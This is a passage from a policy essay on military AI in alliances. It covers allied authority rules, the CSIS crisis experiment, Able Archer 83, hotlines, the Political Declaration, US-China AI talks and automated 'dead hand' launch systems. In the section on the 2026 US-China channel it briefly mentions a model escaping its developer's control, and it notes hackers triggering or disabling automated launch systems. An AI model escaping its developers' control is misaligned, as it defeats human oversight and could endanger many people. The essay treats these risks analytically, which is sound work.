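Allies can also agree on how to consult without sharing the final decision. In December 2024 the United States and Japan announced their first Guidelines for Extended Deterrence. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Guidelines for Extended Deterrence* (2024), the guidelines reinforce existing procedures for consultation and communication and cover the messages the two governments send to deter an attack.

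*Japan, US to Communicate on Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that the guidelines were the first written statement that Japan could convey its views on a possible American use of nuclear weapons. Japan has no veto, because the US president still has sole authority to order a nuclear attack. But being heard should make abandonment less likely to surprise Japan, and it gives Japan a chance to object if it fears being drawn into a nuclear war.

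The two governments announced the guidelines but kept their contents secret. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the guidelines are believed to cover standards and intergovernmental procedures for nuclear use. They came out of talks that began in 2010, so reaching agreement took about 14 years. They also depend on officials having time to talk, which an autonomous system may not allow.

### Oktenli's three steps

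In July 2026 Oktenli proposed closing this gap with "authority interoperability", in which allies would make their rules about who may act as compatible as their data. The proposal mainly concerns autonomous weapons, but much of it could apply to decision-support systems.

The first step is for each ally to publish a national authority profile, a standard declaration of what its systems may engage, what triggers human review and how to recall a pending action. A coalition commander who borrowed another navy's drone boat, as crews have done in the Maritime Big Play exercises, would then know beforehand whether it could fire without human approval.

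Publishing the profiles would also help adversaries, who could learn where the alliance hesitates without having to probe for it. The US-Japan guidelines suggest a safer model. Allies could exchange full profiles privately and publish only the points they have in common, such as a promise that a person can always recall a weapon. They could also compare profiles and close the worst gaps between them before publishing anything.

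Allies may also act less consistently than their profiles suggest. Suppose two allies both require human review whenever civilians may be present. If one country's software detects people inside vehicles and the other's does not, the same convoy will trigger a review in only one force. Commanders would need to know each system's profile and how well the system recognises the conditions in it.

Oktenli's second step is a shared, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country owns it. This addresses entrapment, because a partner that saw a mistake coming could stop it. But the right to halt an ally's defences could also leave that ally exposed. Both the benefit and the risk depend largely on how many governments must agree to a halt.

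Suppose three allies share a system. Each has a 50% chance of recognising a mistaken engagement in time, and a 10% chance of wrongly trying to halt a genuine defence. If they judge independently, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Who can halt the system | Mistaken engagements stopped | Genuine defences wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 27% |
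| Any two of the three | 50% | 3% |
| All three together | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Letting any one ally halt the system stops the most mistakes, but it could undermine deterrence. If a rival would otherwise put the chance of a response at 0.25, a 27% chance of a wrongful halt would lower that estimate to about 0.18, below the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example. Requiring two allies to agree on a halt would keep the estimate at about 0.24 and stop as many mistakes as the owner would alone, but collecting the second vote might take longer than the engagement.

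A common halt procedure could also let an enemy stop every ally's systems at once by forging the command. Allies could reduce that risk by using the same steps but giving each country its own secret codes.

The third step would add an autonomy annex to talks on extended deterrence, such as those between the United States and Japan. The annex would set out in advance how allies would tell one another about an autonomous engagement, review it and, if necessary, walk it back. This step is probably the easiest of the three to adopt, because it builds on talks that already take place and governments would not have to publish the annex.

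An annex would be useful in the hours after a ship is sunk, when allies must decide whether to defend the action, apologise or call it a malfunction. If three governments gave three different explanations, they would look evasive. Even a single honest explanation might not be believed, though. Lin-Greenberg asks how an alliance should respond if a rival blames an attack on a flawed algorithm. The rival would have as much reason to doubt that explanation if it came from the alliance.

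Oktenli argues for these steps but does not test them. He notes that they would formalise what allied staffs already negotiate informally under time pressure. That makes the proposal more realistic than a new treaty, but staffs may keep some arrangements informal because their governments could not agree to them in writing.

### Who writes the common rule?

Consensus can produce a weak rule, and how it is weak depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose five governments want a person to spend at least 0, 10, 20, 30 and 120 seconds, respectively, checking an AI recommendation. If failure means that each keeps its own rule, the first government can veto any common minimum, and the alliance ends up with no common required check. If failure means that nobody may act on AI advice at all, the most cautious government can hold out for a 120-second minimum, which may be too slow to stop a missile.

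The allies could avoid both results by agreeing on different rules for different tasks. A country may insist on long checks before strikes but accept short ones for interceptors. The 2019 agreement between the United States and Singapore started more narrowly, limiting joint work on AI to humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. Lin-Greenberg thinks starting this way could yield lessons for other operations. However, disaster relief does not test whether a procedure works when an enemy is attempting deception.

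States with advanced AI may also set the procedures their allies follow. An ally without its own models has little basis for disputing how a partner's model should work, and may have to accept the partner's approval steps along with the software. Lin-Greenberg expects countries that master military AI to gain influence over an alliance's doctrine, and points to Estonia, whose expertise gave it a leading role in NATO's thinking on cyber warfare despite its small size. This suggests that expertise can matter as much as military strength. But small states may find advanced AI harder to develop than cyber expertise because it requires so much data and money.

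Unequal capability can also cause resentment between allies. During the Kosovo air war of 1999, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and little training with them, so a handful of allies did most of the work. If future operations require AI, the states that have it may resent carrying the burden, and the rest may resent having no say. Wasser and Wallin (2025), in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone*, urge allies to build the foundations for working together before a war, while each country is still developing its systems.

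Differing national attitudes toward AI could make it harder for allies to agree on a common rule. In a 2018 Ipsos survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43% of respondents in Turkey and 40% in Poland said they trusted AI, compared with 34% in Spain, 25% in the United States, 21% in Canada, 17% in South Korea and 13% in Japan. In another Ipsos survey, published in 2019, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans.

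These figures predate the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people have since used, so they are too old to show what people think now. They also describe the public, not the officers who would follow a procedure. But they are still a reason to expect allies to disagree, because a government facing strong opposition at home might refuse to let a partner use such weapons on its territory.

### What have studies tested?

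No published study appears to have measured whether common AI procedures make escalation more or less likely when allies act together. NATO's changes in the 1970s and the Afghan Mission Network involved shared procedures but not AI. When Lin-Greenberg wrote in 2020, the effects of AI on deterrence and on the reassurance of allies were still questions for future research.

The closest test is a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set the United States and Japan against China in a future where all three had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to a move-by-move account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect. The United States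 and Japan then held joint exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The allies set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched.

China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft, which China shot down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at both allied fleets, and the allies withdrew.

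RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The account suggests two further causes: the Americans could not interpret a move that a machine had proposed, and players attacked uncrewed vehicles more readily than crewed ones. The United States and Japan already acted together after the opening cyberattack, so better coordination between them would not have removed either cause, and it might have sped up their joint response. However, an agreed rule for responding to attacks on uncrewed craft could have made the two allies pause before killing a crew.

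The game does not show which effect would be stronger, because RAND did not compare allies who shared a procedure with allies who did not. It was also a single game, and different players might have chosen differently. Running the same crisis many times, with some allied teams using a common rule and others their own national rules, would give a direct comparison.

Experts in a later tabletop game were more optimistic about common rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran the game with the Hoover Institution to examine how uncrewed ships and aircraft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt shared safety rules even if China rejected them or broke its word, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Such rules could prevent some accidents caused by one side's machines alone. This conclusion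 is expert judgement, as the game did not measure how many accidents the rules would prevent.

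## Is a crisis safer when rivals know how each side uses AI?

Allies who agree on common rules must also decide how much to tell their rivals about those rules. CSIS has tested how knowing about a rival's AI affects experienced officials in a simulated crisis. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow may have misread a procedure that the allies practised every year.

### The CSIS experiment

In early 2023 CSIS ran the crisis games described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. Every player made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally, Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a rival nuclear power. The researchers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did.

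The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The informed group learned how capable the AI was, while the uninformed group knew only that Purple used AI, not how well or for which decisions.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic steps, rated from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of steps they chose or in how severe the steps were overall.

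The uninformed group did more mid-level probing, though. Level 3 steps, which CSIS interprets as tests of the rival's abilities and resolve, made up 23 of its choices (60%), compared with 14 (36%) in the informed group. The informed group chose the mildest steps 10 times and the uninformed group 4 times. Informed players expected Purple's AI to notice weak signals, so they saw less need for strong ones. The uninformed group also sought more diplomatic contact, because it wanted each side to understand the other's AI.

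In the second round, Purple's missiles hit two Orange bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck Green's warning radars, satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The informed and uninformed groups did not differ significantly in either round in how they rated the risk that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation. But in the third round the uninformed group chose significantly stronger conventional strikes. Its players argued that stronger strikes might stop the war sooner, while the informed group kept its strikes limited so that Purple could still back down.

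Knowing about Purple's AI also gave players ideas about how to attack it. The informed group discussed confusing the software that advised Purple's leaders, partly to slow the crisis down, while the uninformed group preferred to attack weapons. This difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests a drawback of openness that a government would have to weigh.

### How much can 29 players establish?

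A sample this small can easily miss a large effect. Suppose secrecy raised the share of players who chose a risky strike from 20% to 50%. With 14 or 15 players in each group, a standard test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 39 players per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% equally often would take about 290 per group. So the lack of a significant difference in perceived nuclear risk is weak evidence that there is no difference.

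CSIS reports no significance test for the gap in probing. If every choice were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But each player made three choices after talking with others in the room, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of those choices. The percentages also correspond to about 77 choices, although 29 players choosing three steps each would make 87.

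The stronger strikes in the last round passed a significance test, but CSIS made at least six such comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

The design also limits what the results can show. CSIS treats the first-round findings as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but every player faced a rival with AI, so there was no comparison group without it. The informed group also learned that the two sides' capabilities were balanced. Players told that Purple was far ahead might have acted sooner out of fear.

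CSIS calls for more players, more levels of AI capability and more participants from outside the United States. Experimental wargames have simplified rules so that researchers can run them dozens or hundreds of times (Rautenbach, 2025, *Play to prevent*). A larger version of the CSIS game could also test standardisation, which CSIS did not, by describing an allied procedure to one group and leaving the other to guess.

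### Able Archer 83 and the RYaN computer model

In Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, staff at allied headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war by requesting permission to use nuclear weapons and sending simulated orders to fire them. They were rehearsing a shared allied procedure, though without AI. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American nuclear missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

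In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a programme to look for signs of a surprise attack, called RYaN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad watched for clues such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that many of them did not believe an attack was coming but reported the clues because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat these reports as fresh evidence of danger, even though its own requests had prompted them.

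The KGB also had a computer model. According to a 1990 review by an American intelligence advisory board, it combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet leaders considered 60 adequate and anything below 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The model was an early decision-support system, though it did not use machine learning. American leaders didn't know which of their actions lowered the score, so they could not deliberately avoid them. If Moscow had told them which indicators it was watching, they might have avoided some alarming steps. But they could also have used that information to hide real preparations for an attack, which is a good reason for a state to keep its warning indicators secret.

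### How alarmed was Moscow?

Some Soviet forces did react to the exercise. Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, wrote in a memo released in 2021 that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. When Perroots saw signs of unusual activity in 1983, he advised his commander not to raise American readiness. A procedure that automatically matched any Soviet alert would have removed that choice.

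Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack is much less certain. American intelligence analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 reviewers disagreed and warned that relations might have been on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones also takes the danger seriously in *Able Archer 83* (2016). Simon Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise and that RYaN was still far from a working system.

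The memo and Miles's account could both be largely right, because extra readiness during a rival's exercise can be an ordinary precaution. The case is better evidence that rehearsing an allied procedure can prompt military precautions than that this exercise nearly caused a nuclear war.

Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, has said he reported that the alliance was not preparing to attack. If his reports reached Soviet leaders, his access to allied plans may have made the exercise less dangerous.

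Expectations about how a rival fights had also mattered in September, when Petrov dismissed the false missile warning. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that Petrov doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Software that judged each missile track separately would not have compared the number of missiles with the number expected in a first strike. But an opponent could exploit the same expectation by attacking in an unusual way.

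### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

Openness helps only if the rival interprets the information roughly as intended. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, and that AI could make this difference more dangerous.

Western writers usually describe deterrence as a threat to respond if the opponent acts. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" or "holding back", and can include acting first to limit an opponent. The concept applies in peace and war, and combines nuclear and conventional forces with diplomacy and information campaigns. In its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia stresses keeping an adversary in "uncertainty regarding the scale, time and place of retaliatory action".

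If NATO adopted a common AI procedure that cut the time needed to approve a strike from two hours to ten minutes, Estonia might be reassured because help would come sooner. Russian planners who think of deterrence as acting early might conclude that NATO was preparing to do the same. NATO, in turn, could mistake a limited Russian move intended to restrain the alliance for the start of a war.

An AI system could build such a mistake into its assessments. If developers label past Russian exercises according to Western ideas of what counts as a threat, the software will repeat those labels quickly and perhaps with high confidence. A shared allied system would then give every member the same misreading. Allies could reduce this risk by asking specialists on Russia to label some of the data separately and by showing officers where the labels differ.

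Russian strategists also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that it chooses what Russia wants. A detailed account of how NATO's software reaches its recommendations would help Russia do this. If Russia disclosed how it uses AI, NATO would have reason to suspect that the disclosure was an attempt at reflexive control.

The contrast between the two traditions is easy to overstate, because the United States also keeps rivals uncertain about when it would launch, and Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on uncertainty. Zatsepina analyses doctrine and official statements, and makes no claims about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. The article does not discuss allied procedures, so the effect on them is a further inference. Allies could test this inference with little effort by asking Russia specialists to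 read a draft procedure as a suspicious officer in Moscow would.

### Hotlines, notices and incident rules

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of war through openness and contact, without limiting weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control of AI and point to these measures as an alternative.

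One reason is that inspectors cannot yet check AI as they check missiles. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test can reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Even if such a test existed, a government could change the software after the inspectors left.

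Hotlines require much less trust. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that leaders could explain their actions quickly. But a hotline is useless if nobody answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident could leave less time to try again, so rivals would need to agree in advance who takes the call at night and what that person may promise.

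Governments can also give notice of tests and exercises. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had an agreement to announce long-range ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. But a notice only helps if it reaches the radar crews. Norway told Russia before it launched a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never got to the crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

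A habit of giving notice can make a missed notice more alarming. Suppose a rival sees unusual activity at allied nuclear headquarters, and 1% of such activity is preparation for an attack. If the allies announce 95% of their exercises, and an attacker would disguise its preparations with a false announcement half the time, the rival should reason as follows:

| What the rival sees | Chance that it is preparation for an attack |
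|---|---|
| Activity, with no system of notices | 1% |
| Activity that the allies announced | 0.5% |
| Activity that the allies did not announce | 9% |

If each of an alliance's 32 members must announce its own part of an exercise, and each has an independent 99% chance of remembering, all of them will do so only 72% of the time. A common procedure in which one office sends every notice would help. The notices would also need to cover the right events. European rules from 1975 applied to exercises with more than 25,000 troops, so they would not have covered Able Archer, in which staff mostly sent messages. A troop threshold could also miss a test of AI-supported nuclear planning, which might involve only a few dozen people.

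Incident rules govern what forces do when they meet. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at each other, and to signal their intentions. Officers from the two navies met each year to review violations. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in 1985, but it did not stop Soviet ships from practising attacks on American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973.

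Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. For example, it could require an uncrewed boat to keep a set distance from crewed ships and its owner to take responsibility for its behaviour. Either navy could check compliance by watching the boat, without inspecting its software. Rivals could also regulate how a ship approaches when its orders came from a headquarters using decision support, but the approach works less well for the advice itself, because nobody outside the headquarters can see it.

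### What happened to the Political Declaration?

The main American effort to set common standards was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, launched in February 2023. It is not legally binding. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the declaration's ten measures include making systems auditable, giving them well-defined uses, testing them throughout their lives and having senior officials review the most consequential applications.

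By November 2023, 45 countries had joined the Declaration, including many American allies but not China, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The number reached 54 by March 2024, when the endorsing states held their first full meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Russia has not joined either. Rivals can therefore learn from the Declaration what standards the United States and its partners profess, but it gives them no way to check whether those standards are followed, and it contains no promises from the rivals themselves.

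The Declaration's follow-up work seems to have lost momentum. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in February 2026 that the United States was stepping back from leadership in this area. They described the help that members gave other countries as work "previously done", and suggested that a separate series of summits on responsible military AI could take over some of it.

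Those summits have also lost support. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 85 states attended the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but only 40 had endorsed its non-binding document by the end of the month, compared with more than 60 for the previous document. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the document left out a proposal for a permanent forum for governments to discuss military AI. A UN researcher quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* said some governments were uncomfortable with the document's more concrete policies.

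The list of signatories to the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45 states. They include 24 of NATO's 32 members, but not the United States, Poland or any of the three Baltic states. Moscow therefore cannot treat the document as a description of allied practice, especially along Russia's own border. The missing signatures do not prove that NATO is split over how to use AI, because a government may decline to sign for many reasons.

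UN talks on autonomous weapons moved further in 2026. In September, 128 countries agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states supported using the UN expert group's work as a basis for negotiations. But rules for weapons that select their own targets would not cover software that only advises an officer.

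### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing made more progress than the broader declarations. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In 2024, they had affirmed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

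The US and Chinese militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account mentions AI.

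Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai later that month to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. This yearly review resembles the one under the 1972 agreement and could be a natural place to add rules for uncrewed craft.

The AI channel is less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the first AI talks were still due and the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Such incidents might include a model escaping its developer's control, but it is unclear whether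 they would include a model giving bad advice inside a military headquarters.

An incident could affect America's allies even if they aren't included in the hotline between Washington and Beijing. If a Japanese drone using American software collided with a Chinese ship, Beijing might call Washington while Tokyo held the relevant data. An allied procedure could name the government that answers first and set a deadline for the others to send it what they know.

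Zatsepina thinks similar progress with Russia is unlikely soon because of the war in Ukraine. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. NATO can still announce its own exercises and limits without Russia's agreement, though Russia would have no obligation to do the same.

### What can allies safely disclose?

Allies can judge each disclosure by asking how much it would calm a rival that wants to avoid war and how much it would help one planning an attack.

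| Information | Value to a rival that wants to avoid war | Value to a rival planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that AI may never take alone | High | Usually low |
| Whom to contact about an incident | High | Low, if callers must prove who they are |
| That people can halt a system | High | Low, if the halt codes stay secret |
| Dates of major exercises | High | Moderate |
| Models and their settings | Low | High |
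| Training and sensor data | Low | High |
| Exact thresholds for a response | Moderate | High |

A rival does not need a copy of an AI model to learn that the model cannot launch a missile. A copy would help an attacker forge signals but would do little to reassure a rival, because even the model's developers can't fully predict its behaviour. Whether to disclose the exact thresholds for a response is a harder question, because a cautious rival also needs to know what to avoid. Allies could announce which kinds of act they consider most dangerous, such as blinding missile-warning satellites, without saying how much interference would bring a response.

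Limits on what the allies attack may be especially useful. CSIS recommends norms on attacks against nuclear rivals' data-processing and decision systems, since a state that loses them may fear that a nuclear strike is next. If the allies promised not to attack those systems, they would give up a military option, and a rival could abuse the promise by running conventional operations from the same computers. But the rival could see in wartime whether the allies were keeping this promise, while it couldn't check a promise about how their software works.

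Anything the allies disclose must be true of every member. If the alliance announces that a person reviews every strike, but one member lets its air defences fire automatically, a rival that discovers the exception may stop believing the alliance's other statements. Allies would need to check each member's practice before publishing a common limit, and openly state any exceptions, such as interceptors that must fire within seconds.

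## Does a promise of human control weaken a deterrent threat?

A promise that people will always control nuclear weapons should reassure a rival that fears an accidental launch. But the rival also learns that someone could decide not to retaliate. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automating nuclear launch would be one way to make a similar commitment, and allies that agree to require human approval give up that option.

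Research on this trade-off compares automated nuclear threats with human-controlled ones. None of it tests AI decision support or shared allied procedures, so it applies to them only indirectly.

### The argument from commitment

A government can make a nuclear threat more believable by threatening in public, keeping forces on high alert or letting junior officers launch, but in each case a person can still refuse at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation reduces the doubt this creates, because a computer will carry out a suicidal order unless someone has programmed it to weigh the consequences.

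A rival can be deterred even if it thinks the machine is probably switched off. Suppose, as before, that a threat deters only if the rival puts r, the chance of a response, at 0.2 or more. Suppose also that the rival thinks a human leader would respond 10% of the time and a machine always would. If it puts the chance that the machine is on at b, then r = b + 0.1(1 − b), which reaches 0.2 when b is about 0.11, or one in nine. If the rival fully believed a promise of human control, b would fall to zero and r would be 0.1, too low to deter.

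### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument in the United Kingdom with a scenario set in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other AI launches the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and in the second the automated system is on.

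The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of members of parliament (MPs). After the first study, they removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike. To get more precise results from the small sample of MPs, they had each MP read both versions in random order.

| Sample | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Willingness to cross Putin's red line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
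|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% either way | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, 42% to 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version.

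The MPs' answers fit the commitment argument poorly. Automation made them less willing to fight, but they did not think it made a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The result is also fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, but a simple correction for the study's three outcome comparisons raises it to about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In its favour, the researchers had registered the prediction in advance.

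In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarised the findings by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first public sample clearly showed both effects.

Unlike the experiment's participants, a real government would also have to decide whether to believe that the system was on. The threat in the experiment came from an invader trying to keep NATO out, so the experiment did not test whether a promise of human control by NATO would make Russia bolder. That part of the argument remains an inference.

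### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The Soviet Union built something close to an automatic launch system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, would send a message to a radio bunker. The message contained part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it let the bunker operate alone.
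2. Equipment there checked for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it detected both, it composed a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launched themselves and flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order directly to the nuclear missiles. The missiles' own crews had nothing to do.

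The Soviet military rehearsed these steps in November 1984. A command rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test.

Perimeter was not fully automatic, because the general staff had to switch it on and a small crew staffed its bunker. Accounts differ on how much the crew could decide. Blair reported that it only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". West Hawaii Today (2012), in a column about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had visited the bunkers, described a handful of duty officers who might have to decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe a system that would pass launch authority to an official in a bunker. If the crew did have that choice, an attacker could still have hoped that they would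 refuse.

Moscow also kept the system secret, so it could not have deterred an attacker who did not know about it. Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity". People who had worked on Perimeter said it had another purpose, which was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, according to *Perimeter, again*, a WarfareSims blog post that quotes a 2009 *Wired* article. They reasoned that leaders who knew retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch early in a crisis.

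On this account, partly automating *retaliation* could make a crisis safer. In the earlier example, a single alarm had only a 9% chance of being real. A leader who expected to lose the ability to respond might launch on that alarm, but a leader with Perimeter could switch it on and wait to see whether anything exploded. This explanation comes from people who had worked on the system and had reason to describe it favorably, and it depends on Perimeter itself not misfiring.

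The United States relied on pre-delegation instead. Blair reported that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Killing the president would not have prevented a response, but a person would still have made the decision.

### Should the United States build a dead hand?

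In the best-known American proposal, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive in six minutes. They considered building forces more likely to survive an attack, striking first on strategic warning, and placing American missiles close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. Each had drawbacks, so they added a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had already approved, and order it.

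In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) described software with a manual and an automatic mode. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which the software would store. In manual mode, the software would be a decision-support system, showing the president the stored response that best fitted the attack and leaving the decision to the president. In automatic mode, the software would order the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy about the switch.

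O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the time problem was exaggerated. Over a long route, Russia's hypersonic glider, Avangard, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, and American missile submarines are always at sea. O'Brien's deeper objection was that AI might lack reliable data in a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's success at the board game Go, where every piece is visible, but a nuclear enemy has every reason to feed false data to sensors before fighting starts and to destroy the sensors once it does. A machine could launch by mistake if it treated missing data as evidence of an attack, or might fail to retaliate if it ignored the gap.

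Lowther and McGiffin's later article offers a partial safeguard against false alarms. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. How much this helps depends on whether the algorithms' errors are independent. Suppose each of two algorithms gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. If the errors are independent, 30 days in automatic mode would carry about a 0.003% chance of a mistaken launch. If a common fault makes the second algorithm repeat one in ten of the first's false alarms, the chance rises a hundredfold, to about 0.3%.

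Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that hackers could try to trigger a launch to start a war between two of their enemies, or disable the system just before attacking. They also point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Unlike a nuclear strike, that loss was reversible, and share prices recovered.

An automated threat is also hard to withdraw. In the Estonia scenario, NATO might decide to back down but fail to recall one aircraft in time, and the machine would launch even if Putin were willing to accept an apology. An off switch would make this less likely, but a rival that knew about it could expect a frightened leader to use it. The easier the system is to stop, the weaker the commitment and the more its threat resembles an ordinary human one. Lowther and McGiffin's design has this problem because the president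 can choose between the two modes.

### What have governments promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026. It lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

| Government | Statement | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
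| United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
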